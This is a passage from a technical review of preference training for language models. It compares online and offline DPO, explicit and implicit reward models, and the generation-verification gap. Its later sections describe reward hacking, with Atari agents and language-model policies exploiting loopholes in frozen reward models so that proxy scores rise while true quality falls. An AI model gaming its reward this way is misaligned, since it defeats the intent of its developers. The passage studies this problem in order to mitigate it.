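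Zephyr gained more from other models' outputs than from its own, which is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' experiments, where good outputs from a distant policy hardly helped. The models, losses and datasets all differ, and nobody has run both tests on the same model. The "fresh" pairs also weren't equally fresh. At Sun and colleagues' batch size, one round lasts about 480 updates, nearly five times the longest interval between refreshes in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. More frequent refreshing might have helped Llama-3 further, but it's not clear that it would have helped Phi-2, whose outputs lost more than three-quarters of their comparisons before training began.

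For a weak model, then, a sensible default is to train on old pairs first and fresh ones later, the order used with Zephyr. Sun and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3 models followed a similar sequence for reasoning, though with supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. Fresh outputs can only be as good as what the policy is able to write. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) considers this limit basic to online preference training, which it says mostly reshapes what a model already does and adds little new. The choice of source also depends on the judge. PairRM ranks outputs both in the test and in training, so if its rankings differ from people's, the test will favor whichever source does better by PairRM's rankings.

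## Why a frozen reward model can still improve the policy

The equivalence theorems predict that DPO on a fixed set of human preferences will do just as well as training the policy against a reward model learned from those same preferences. Swamy and colleagues found that DPO does worse and considered six possible explanations. They favour the generation-verification gap, mainly because their experiments failed to refute it.

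### The main experiment

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on TL;DR. The reward model and offline DPO started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same set of about 93,000 human preferences. In each round of online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of every post in the preference dataset, and the frozen reward model selected the best and worst as a pair. They then trained the policy for one pass over these pairs, using the model that generated them as the reference model.

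Offline DPO used the original human-labelled pairs, with the same loss, learning rate, batch size and $\beta$. GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The win rates are averages over three runs:

| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
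| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 and 5.9 win-rate points when both started from the same fine-tuned model. A win rate on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so these gaps are probably real, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

The last row is more surprising because the offline DPO policy had already trained on the same human preferences as the reward model. A round of online DPO still raised the smaller policy by another 9.6 points. A second pass over the original pairs raised it by only 2.5, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. The larger policy gained 4.5 points, but there was no two-pass run for comparison.

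Training on fresh outputs might only have taught the policy to write what GPT-4o rates highly, so Swamy and colleagues also computed a score without GPT-4o. This score combines how well the policy's probabilities predict the human choices with a penalty for reverse KL. The extra round of online DPO improved it too.

The two arms differ in more than their training data, which the paper describes as the only difference. The policy wrote all its outputs for a round before that round began, and one round lasts about 730 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues would call the run from the fine-tuned model offline, because every output came from the starting model. That comparison therefore mostly measures the benefit of replacing other models' outputs with the policy's own. The online pairs also contrast the best and worst of 25 summaries, while the original pairs had no such selection. Finally, the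 online runs divided the policy's raw next-token scores by the sampling temperature of 0.1 before computing probabilities, which the paper describes only for these runs. The same small change in the raw scores can then move the log-probabilities up to ten times as far.

### Whose outputs are in the dataset

Tang and colleagues concluded that training on the policy's own outputs is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the outputs help, since the labels come from a model trained on the old pairs. They argue against the explanation but did not design an experiment to test it.

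However, their test of a different explanation is also relevant here. Developers often train reward models on a wider range of text than they use for DPO, so reward models might be better at learning from varied data. For example, someone could learn to judge routes through a maze from some examples in which a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is preferred to anything else, but to find routes, they would need to learn which way to turn in every cell. If this explains the advantage of online training, a narrower dataset should shrink that advantage.

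Swamy and colleagues built such a dataset by having the fine-tuned 1.4B model write both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o pick the better one. Offline DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%. Online DPO reached 58.8% starting from the fine-tuned model and 65.2% starting from the offline DPO policy. Adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO therefore gained 8.4 points, close to the 9.6 points gained with the original dataset, which counts against the explanation.

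But the other gap shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0, about the size of the sampling error. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising because the reward model only relabels the kind of outputs that GPT-4o had already labelled. The smaller gap also suggests that much of the 6.4-point advantage came from training on the policy's own outputs, as Tang and colleagues would expect. The 8.4-point gain is consistent with this, since the offline DPO policy generated new outputs for that round. A weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and graded the results.

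### Regularization

In Song and colleagues' more specific theory, fresh outputs help because they keep reverse KL under control. If that were the whole benefit, adding a KL penalty to DPO should match full online training, but HyPO, which does this, still did worse than PPO. Offline methods without a reference model should also do badly, yet one of them, SimPO, performs well on several benchmarks. Online methods also still win on some tasks where staying near the reference model matters little. Swamy and colleagues conclude that regularization explains only part of the gap between online and offline methods.

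They also argue that both arms of their experiment used the same regularizer, so regularization can't explain the difference between them. This argument is less convincing, because DPO's regularizer acts only on the outputs in the training pairs. If the policy wrote those outputs, the regularizer restrains what the policy tends to write, which Song and colleagues say offline DPO fails to do. For example, if offline DPO has inadvertently raised the probability of an odd summary, the policy may write that summary in the next round, the reward model may rank it last, and the DPO loss will then make it rarer. Without a comparison at equal reverse KL, like the one Tang and colleagues made, the experiment can't rule out regularization as an explanation.

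*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, similarly explains that DPO's derivation drops a constraint on the form of the best policy. As a result, every solution of RLHF is also a solution of DPO, but DPO has additional ones. If the reward model's scores are bounded, the leaky policy in the three-output example is one of these additional solutions. The equivalence theorems exclude this case by assuming that the reward model can represent every reward a policy can imply, however extreme.

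### Easier optimization

Fresh outputs might also make the training problem easier to solve. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) argues that offline training has to escape additional poor solutions. But the paper compared DPO with PPO, and Swamy and colleagues doubt that its argument applies to two runs with the same loss and the same number of pairs.

A subtler version is the Sudoku argument, that redundant examples can make a solution easier to find. If so, more fresh outputs should help further. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts by adding posts from the fine-tuning dataset, which had no human preference data. The policy wrote summaries of these posts and the reward model ranked them. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the 1.4B model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the 2.8B model, both increases well within the sampling error.

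In *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Li and Xu (2023) compared three methods on simulated decision problems. The first was DPO, the second trained the policy on its own outputs with a learned reward model, and the third also used new prompts without any preference labels. The third clearly did best, even when the policy already had a good representation of the problem. Li and Xu attribute this to the reward model's ability to generalize, which the policy can benefit from only if it trains on enough outputs and prompts beyond the original data.

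The two results are compatible if the benefit levels off. A policy trained on summaries of some 93,000 posts may have little left to learn from the reward model, whereas the simulated policies trained on much less data. Swamy and colleagues' test shows that adding redundant data beyond the first batch doesn't help, but the first batch may have made the problem easier. Runs with far fewer prompts would have tested that directly.

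### Explicit and implicit reward models

Another possibility is that reward models generalize better than policies. Every DPO policy defines an *implicit reward model*, whose score is $\beta$ times the log-ratio in the DPO loss. An ordinary reward model, which has a separate scoring layer, is called *explicit*.

Swamy and colleagues trained both kinds from the same starting model on the same pairs. They also trained an implicit version without the reference model, whose score is simply the output's log-probability under the policy, times a constant. They then measured the likelihood that each model gave to people's choices on new pairs, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

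| Reward model | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Implicit, no reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Implicit, from DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |

These figures partly reflect the scale of the scores. With $\beta = 0.05$, a difference of 4 between two log-ratios gives the correct choice a likelihood of only 0.55, even though the model ranks the pair correctly. A *best-of-N* test avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking. A policy writes $N$ summaries, the reward model selects one, and GPT-4o compares it with a human summary. For large enough $N$, the order was the same as in the table, whether the outputs came from the fine-tuned model or the DPO policy.

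The evidence supports this explanation, but Swamy and colleagues consider it incomplete. The explicit model was already better on pairs like those in its training data, so something must make it easier to learn from the same examples.

### The generation-verification gap

Their own explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing a good one. Computer scientists call this a *generation-verification gap*. The maze has this gap because checking a finished route is much easier than knowing every correct turn.

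A language model faces a similar problem because it writes one token at a time. Before choosing a token, it has to take into account everything that could follow. For a reward $r$, the best policy (with an entropy bonus and no reference model) chooses token $a$ after the text $s$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} e^{r(y)}$$

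Suppose a summary can begin with "My" or "The". The two summaries beginning with "My" have rewards of 2 and 0, and the two beginning with "The" both have a reward of 1. The sums of the exponentiated rewards are $e^2 + e^0 = 8.4$ for "My" and $e^1 + e^1 = 5.4$ for "The", so the best policy begins with "My" 61% of the time. The right probability for the first word therefore depends on the rewards of all four summaries, while a reward model only has to score the summary it receives.

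DPO learns these $Q$ values directly, because they are the policy's next-token scores, up to a constant. Explicit reward modelling learns $r$, and reinforcement learning then turns $r$ into next-token scores. In theory either function determines the other, but one may be much more complicated.

Swamy and colleagues argue that online training needs less human data than offline DPO. In online training, the developer first finds a fairly simple judge that fits the human preferences, then finds the best policy for that judge. This procedure can produce only policies that are optimal for some simple judge, while offline DPO has to choose among all policies. Suppose there are about a million possible policies ($2^{20}$), of which 32 ($2^5$) are optimal for some simple judge. If each human comparison eliminates half of the remaining candidates, choosing among the 32 takes 5 comparisons, while choosing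 among the million takes 20.

They prove a version of this for the case where the developer's policies include the best one for every simple reward model. In that case, fitting a simple reward model and optimizing against it gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the human choices, offline, with the search limited to policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. They know of no practical way to impose that limit in offline training.

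One objection to Swamy and colleagues' account is that the policies and reward models come from the same network, so there should be as many possible reward models as possible policies. The account therefore needs another assumption, that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples even when they could represent complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues cite several lines of research that support this but don't commit to a particular reason for it. The assumption also reconciles their account with the data-processing inequality. A reward model adds no information about people beyond what is in its training data, but a tendency to learn simple reward models works like a correct guess about what human preferences are like.

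Shi and colleagues give a related mathematical example in which the reward depends on only a few features, and learning it takes less data than DPO needs. The example relies on an unusual form of reward model and an estimation method tailored to the true reward, so it doesn't show that ordinary training has the same advantage.

Swamy and colleagues argue that summaries are easier to judge than to write. In their best-of-N tests, a 1.4B reward model selected summaries from a 6.9B policy about as well as a 6.9B reward model did. For a 1.4B policy, a 6.9B reward model was also no better than a 1.4B one. Larger policies did improve the results. These findings would fit the idea that judging needs a smaller network than writing, but a shortage of preference data could also keep larger reward models from doing better.

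### Tests without a gap

If this account is correct, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction on the 1.4B model in two ways.

One experiment made the writing task easier by asking for summaries of only two words. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, chose the winners and graded the final policies on 6,000 posts. The fine-tuned model won 6.3% of comparisons, and offline DPO won 21.9%. A further round of online DPO raised the win rate by 1.3 points to 23.2%, compared with a gain of 9.6 points for full-length summaries.

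To make judging harder, one experiment replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. The reward model never sees the human-written summary, so a perfect judge would have to know that summary for every post, and a model with that knowledge could write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a further round of online DPO scored 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

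Both results match the prediction, but other explanations could also account for them. There are so few sensible two-word summaries that the dataset may cover them well, in which case Song and colleagues' theory also predicts little benefit from fresh outputs. A policy sampling at a temperature of 0.1 also mostly picks its most probable words, so many of its 25 two-word summaries may have been identical, leaving few distinct summaries for the reward model to rank.

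In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the human summary may just be inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help under any explanation in which the reward model contributes to the policy's improvement. A more decisive experiment would use a task where judging is as hard as writing, but where the reward model is still accurate and there are too many possible outputs for a dataset to cover.

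Swamy and colleagues also varied the amount of human preference data. Starting from the fine-tuned model, online DPO stayed about 10 to 12 points ahead of offline DPO at every size they tried. Their account implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, when even the more complicated function becomes learnable. They infer that summarization would need far more data than the full dataset contains to close it. That is possible, but the gap could also stay constant because the policy's own outputs are better training material. The 10 to 12 point gaps appear only in the preprint. In the version submitted to ICLR 2026, the corresponding gaps on the full dataset are 6.4 and 5.9 points, as shown in the main results table.

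### Judging without being able to write

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that implicit reward models often rank outputs less accurately than explicit ones, but they dispute Swamy and colleagues' explanation. Swamy and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the implicit reward model having to learn something as complicated as writing. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to.

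An implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every wrong one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\delta = \beta = 1$. In that case, if the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still write a correct answer only about three times in a billion.

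An experiment confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained as an implicit reward model distinguished correct from incorrect cycles in new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit version. The implicit model never produced a correct cycle when asked to write one.

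Their alternative explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on the exact words. Take four one-word answers, "Yes", "No", "Sure" and "Nope", each with a probability of 25%. Training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" might change the probabilities to 44% and 11%, leaving "Sure" and "Nope" at 22% each. The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" are still equal, so the model has learned nothing about them. An explicit reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of it. If "Sure" has a representation similar to that of "Yes", its score rises too. (The example follows their theorem in assuming that training changes only the last layer.)

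With longer answers, the implicit model can do worse than chance on paraphrased answers, because making one word more probable can make its synonyms less probable in the same position. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agree with a statement, then paraphrased the answers. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly.

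They also tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
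| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models generalized better than implicit ones when the wording changed, but equally well or worse when the subject changed. Fresh outputs for familiar prompts mostly bring new wording, which is where explicit models have the advantage.

This weakens one of Swamy and colleagues' arguments without refuting their main claim. They took the explicit model's better fit to new pairs as a sign that it had a simpler function to learn, but the Hamiltonian result shows that an implicit model can judge well without learning to write. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better *policies* than DPO, and add that DPO's dependence on exact words could be another cause.

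The Hamiltonian result also shows a weakness of offline training. The model fitted its preference data perfectly and still couldn't write a correct answer. But fresh outputs wouldn't have helped, because the judge can't select a correct cycle if the policy never writes one.

The two-word test result doesn't fit well with the explanation based on wording. Synonyms should cause an implicit model the most trouble when outputs are very short, so an explicit reward model should have helped, but the gain was close to zero. GPT-4o's pairs may have contained most of the sensible two-word summaries, leaving few unfamiliar words for the implicit model to score incorrectly.

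### How far the best outputs are from the starting model

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the benefit of fresh outputs depends on how often the starting model already writes the best outputs. If it writes them often, old data should be enough. If it rarely does, training has to shift a lot of probability toward them, and fresh outputs help at each stage.

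They tested this with rewards that depend only on an output's length, so that they knew the true reward exactly. The policies still trained against a reward model learned from preferences. There were three settings:

- *Min Length*: shorter is better, so the best outputs are ones that the starting model rarely writes.
- *Mode Length*: the best length is the dataset's average of 203, which is typical of the starting model.
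- *Skew Length*: shorter is better again, but 95% of the outputs in the preference data have been cut short, so the data differ from what the starting model writes.

Tajwar and colleagues trained with PPO and varied how many outputs PPO collected before replacing them. With the smallest batch, every update used outputs from the current policy, while the largest batch lasted for four updates. Fresher outputs led to faster progress and better results in Min Length. Freshness made a larger difference in Skew Length and little difference in Mode Length.

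Online DPO showed the same pattern, learning faster than offline DPO and reaching a better result in Min Length and Skew Length, while all methods performed similarly in Mode Length. Fresher outputs also gave better results on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human preferences. Tajwar and colleagues note that people tend to prefer much longer outputs than models normally write, so real tasks probably resemble Min Length more than Mode Length in this respect.

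Min Length is a problem for the generation-verification account. Judging which output is shorter is easy, but so is writing the shortest one, since the policy only has to stop immediately. Fresh outputs helped even though there is hardly any gap between the two tasks. A simpler mechanism could explain this. Suppose the preference data mostly compare outputs of 180 and 220 words, and the reward model learns that shorter is better. Once the policy writes 100-word outputs, the reward model can rank 90 words above 110, even though the dataset doesn't contain that comparison. The policy then moves towards 90 words, and the process repeats.

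This mechanism requires the judge's rule to hold outside the original data, but it doesn't require writing to be difficult. It fits Li and Xu's emphasis on the reward model's ability to generalize. The generation-verification gap could still add to the benefit on tasks such as summarization, where writing well is hard.

Tajwar and colleagues also offer a theory based on the two directions of KL. Methods that minimize reverse KL concentrate probability on some of the best outputs, while supervised methods that minimize forward KL spread it over all of them and so move more slowly. This helps explain why supervised fine-tuning on winners falls behind. It explains less about the gap between online and offline DPO, because both lower the probability of losing outputs, which Tajwar and colleagues show has a similar concentrating effect.

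### Larger models and other tasks

Swamy and colleagues ran all their experiments on versions of one summarization task, with policies of at most 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries for every result except the ROUGE-L test and the score based on human choices. Tang and colleagues found that the advantage of online training shrank with larger policies, so the gap that Swamy and colleagues measured may not be the same size in current models.

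*Aletheia* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to evaluate computer code, and a program checked their answers. The fixed dataset for DPO contained 100 outputs per prompt from models of the same family and sizes, so it resembled what the policies would write. Offline DPO on this dataset rivalled fully online GRPO for the larger models. For a capable model, a fixed set of outputs close to its own may therefore provide much of the benefit of fresh ones, at least when the scores are reliable.

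*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested whether a model can improve with a judge no more capable than itself. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own outputs improved the policy no more than using the same judge with a prompt alone. The paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy. That is a gap in capability between two models, whereas Swamy and colleagues describe a gap between two tasks. Their policies did improve with reward models of the same size, but those reward models had learned from human preferences.

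The same paper compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter judge that differed only in whose outputs they were trained to evaluate. Judges trained on other models' outputs became more accurate on outputs of that kind but did not produce better policies. The judge trained on the policy's own outputs did better. To be useful, a judge must therefore be accurate on what the policy writes, not just easy to learn.

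## Where a frozen reward model goes wrong

A reward model learns from comparisons of outputs that an earlier model wrote, usually the starting model. The policy's first fresh outputs look much like them. But each update makes high-scoring outputs a little more common, including any the reward model overrates. After thousands of updates, the policy may mostly write text unlike anything in the comparisons. This is a case of *distribution shift*, in which a model has to make predictions on data that differ from its training data. It is especially harmful because the policy moves towards high scores rather than drifting at random, and an output can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model misjudges it. This leads to overoptimization, in which the reward model's score continues to rise while true quality falls.

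### A frozen reward model in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, gave an early demonstration with nine video games. Their reward model learned from comparisons between short clips of play. In most experiments a program made the comparisons according to the real game score, so the labels were accurate. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, mostly of the agent's recent play, and updated the reward model as they came in. The researchers then froze the final reward model from each game's best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

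The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though its own reward model had already learned from every comparison. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score collapsed, because it had found loopholes in the reward model. The comparisons came from the first agent's play, and nothing kept the new agent to similar behaviour. Agents whose reward model was still learning also found exploits, but these didn't last, because new comparisons soon covered them.

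### The overoptimization curve

Tracking this decline in language models with human judges would take a very large number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore introduced the gold-model design that Tang and colleagues later used. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons. PPO then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each frozen proxy, without a KL penalty. The average gold score followed the curve

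$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the reverse KL from the starting policy, whose own score is zero. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves, and $\beta$ how fast the improvement wears off. In these experiments $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxies grew.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, where it equals $\beta d$. For example, if $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when KL is 20 and returns to zero when KL reaches 148. For any values of the constants, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. If a larger proxy lowers $\beta$ to 0.16, the peak rises to 1.34 and moves to a KL of 70, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more training before quality declines.

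The researchers also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, for which the curve is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose this formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to data already collected.

One of their prompts was a riddle about something full of holes that still holds water. Among 10 outputs, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, though the gold model rated that answer far lower (−0.34, against 0.48 for the sponge). Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Single prompts are much noisier than averages, and this one also shows that the gold model is an imperfect substitute for a human judge.

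Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a gap between the proxy's score and the gold score. The first is noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If an output scores two points above average, its true reward is on average only one point above average, and the other point is noise. This slows progress but cannot reverse it, since a higher score still predicts a better output. Noise therefore can't explain the decline, which they attribute mainly to the second reason, distribution shift, as in the earlier example of the reward model that overrated padded summaries.

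More data helped only if it was new. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved it. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL as the smaller one. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The policy moved less, but its gold score at any given KL was unchanged. Gao and colleagues warned that the KL penalty result might depend on their settings.

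### How much optimization the data can support

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall but not every detail of the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula did. So overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model, and the logarithm in the formula may not be essential.

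Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats training as a choice among candidates whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ outputs, and a fraction $p$ of them suit any given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other outputs, so the policy can gain only by choosing well among roughly $2pM$ candidates. The best of $N$ such draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. A limit of $K$ on the KL gives a similar bound, and together they limit the gain to

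$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With 100,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the data support a KL of 7.6 and a gain of at most $3.9\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons raise these figures only to 9.9 and $4.5\sigma$. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. These specific figures don't apply to PPO, which used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

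To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 outputs per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. The experiments involved no human labels or policy training.

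The theory also leaves out two important features of real reward models. Real reward models are useful because they generalize, but the theory assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison of two outputs provides no information about a third. Real reward models can also be systematically wrong about unfamiliar outputs, which causes overoptimization. The theory explains why performance stops improving but not why it declines, because its reward model gives every output the correct expected reward given the data, so optimizing harder never makes the policy worse on average.

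### Reweighting the original comparisons

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama try to correct such errors using only existing human comparisons. Their method, OCRM, gives more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy is likely to write.

Let $\pi_i$ be the current policy and $\ell_\phi$ the reward model's loss on one comparison. The loss that matters for further training is the average over pairs from $\pi_i$:

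$$\mathcal{L}_i(\phi) = \sum_{x,\,y_w,\,y_l} P(x)\,\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)\;\ell_\phi(x,y_w,y_l)$$

If the reference model wrote the dataset, its pairs have the same distribution with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of $\pi_i$. Multiplying and dividing by the reference probabilities turns the sum into an average over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[w\,\ell_\phi(x,y_w,y_l)\big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

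The human preference probability doesn't appear in the weight, because people's choice between two given outputs doesn't depend on which model wrote them. So the old labels are still correct, and only the frequency of the pairs has to change.

Suppose summaries are short, medium or long, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reward model can only add a fixed number of points, $b$, for each step up in length. In the dataset, 90% of the pairs compare a short summary with a medium one and 10% compare a medium one with a long one. The best fit is $b = 0.78$, so the reward model scores longer summaries higher. Now suppose the policy has started to write longer summaries, so that 10% of its own pairs would compare short with medium and 90% would compare medium with long. For those pairs, the best fit is $b = -0.78$. OCRM finds this value from the old dataset by weighting the short-medium pairs by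 1/9 and the medium-long pairs by 9.

A more flexible reward model could give each length its own score and so fit both kinds of pair at once. The weights would then make no difference with unlimited data and would only add noise with limited data. Reweighting therefore helps only if the reward model cannot fit human preferences everywhere and has to give up accuracy in some places to gain it in others. In the example, the corrected model ranks medium above long, as it should, but now wrongly ranks short above medium.

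As with WPO, the weights can't supply missing pairs. Very large weights are also a problem, because the paper's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

Retraining the reward model after every update would be far too slow, so OCRM works in rounds:

1. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled outputs.
2. Compute the weights for the new policy and retrain the reward model on the original comparisons.
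3. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty.
4. Reset PPO's value network and optimizer, then begin the next round.

An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training pairs and judged the finished policies against reference answers. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations in parentheses, and the others are single runs:

| Model and task | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
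|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, TL;DR | 62.9% (2.7) | 71.4% (2.9) | 73.6% (1.7) |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, TL;DR (GRPO) | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TL;DR | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

For summarization, three rounds of OCRM raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%, with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and grader. OCRM used as many sampled outputs as PPO did, so the gain doesn't come from more sampling. The two extra rounds of reward-model training raised the total time for Pythia 1B from 549 to 653 minutes. The gains on chat were much smaller, at 3 to 4 points.

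### How much the weights contribute

OCRM changes several things at once. An ablation on Pythia 1B, with one run for each version, tested some of them separately:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with only the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Three rounds of OCRM beat PPO by 12.1 points, and 7.9 of those came from moving the KL reference while the original reward model stayed frozen. The corrected reward model added 4.2 points in the comparison with three rounds, or 1.1 with two. Standard deviations between runs in the main experiment were 2 to 3 points, so one run per version is too few to tell whether the correction had any effect.

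The weights are so close to 1 that a large effect is unlikely. The language experiments raised each weight to the power of 0.001 to control the noise. If the current policy is $e^{50}$ times as likely as the reference model to write a pair, that pair gets a weight of $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. A second adjustment caps the ratio at 10 before applying the exponent, which leaves a maximum weight of 1.002. Pairs that the policy has become much less likely to write can lose a little more weight. A ratio of $e^{-50}$, for example, gives a weight of 0.95. In the three-length example, the exponent alone turns the weights of 1/9 and 9 into 0.998 and 1.002. The best $b$ stays at 0.78, whereas a full correction would make it −0.78.

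The paper describes this exponent as roughly averaging the single-token ratios, since its chat outputs had 106 tokens, but that average would need an exponent of about 0.009. Even an average over both outputs in a pair would need about 0.005. In a separate test without the cap, the win rates were 74.3% for an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If the weights were responsible for the gain, one would expect a stronger correction to change the result in some consistent way, at least until noise took over, but these win rates show no trend.

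Retraining might help even if the weights do nothing. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may make different mistakes, which would stop the policy from exploiting the first model's. The ablation lacks the obvious control, a reward model retrained with equal weights. The best support for reweighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, a reward model with only four hidden units, and weights at full strength. There OCRM came close to the best possible policy in three rounds, while PPO stalled. The reward model was too small to fit the whole reward function, which is when the theory predicts a benefit.

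In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) later tested moving the reference on its own, without reweighting. They used the same summarization task and gold model, but trained with GRPO. Pythia 1B rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, above the 73.6% that OCRM reached. Pythia 2.8B rose from 68.5% to 76.4% and Qwen2.5 0.5B from 54.1% to 70.2%, while Qwen2.5 1.5B stayed at about 82%. The method also needs many more training steps, so the comparison with OCRM isn't exact, but the results show that gains of this size don't require a corrected reward model.

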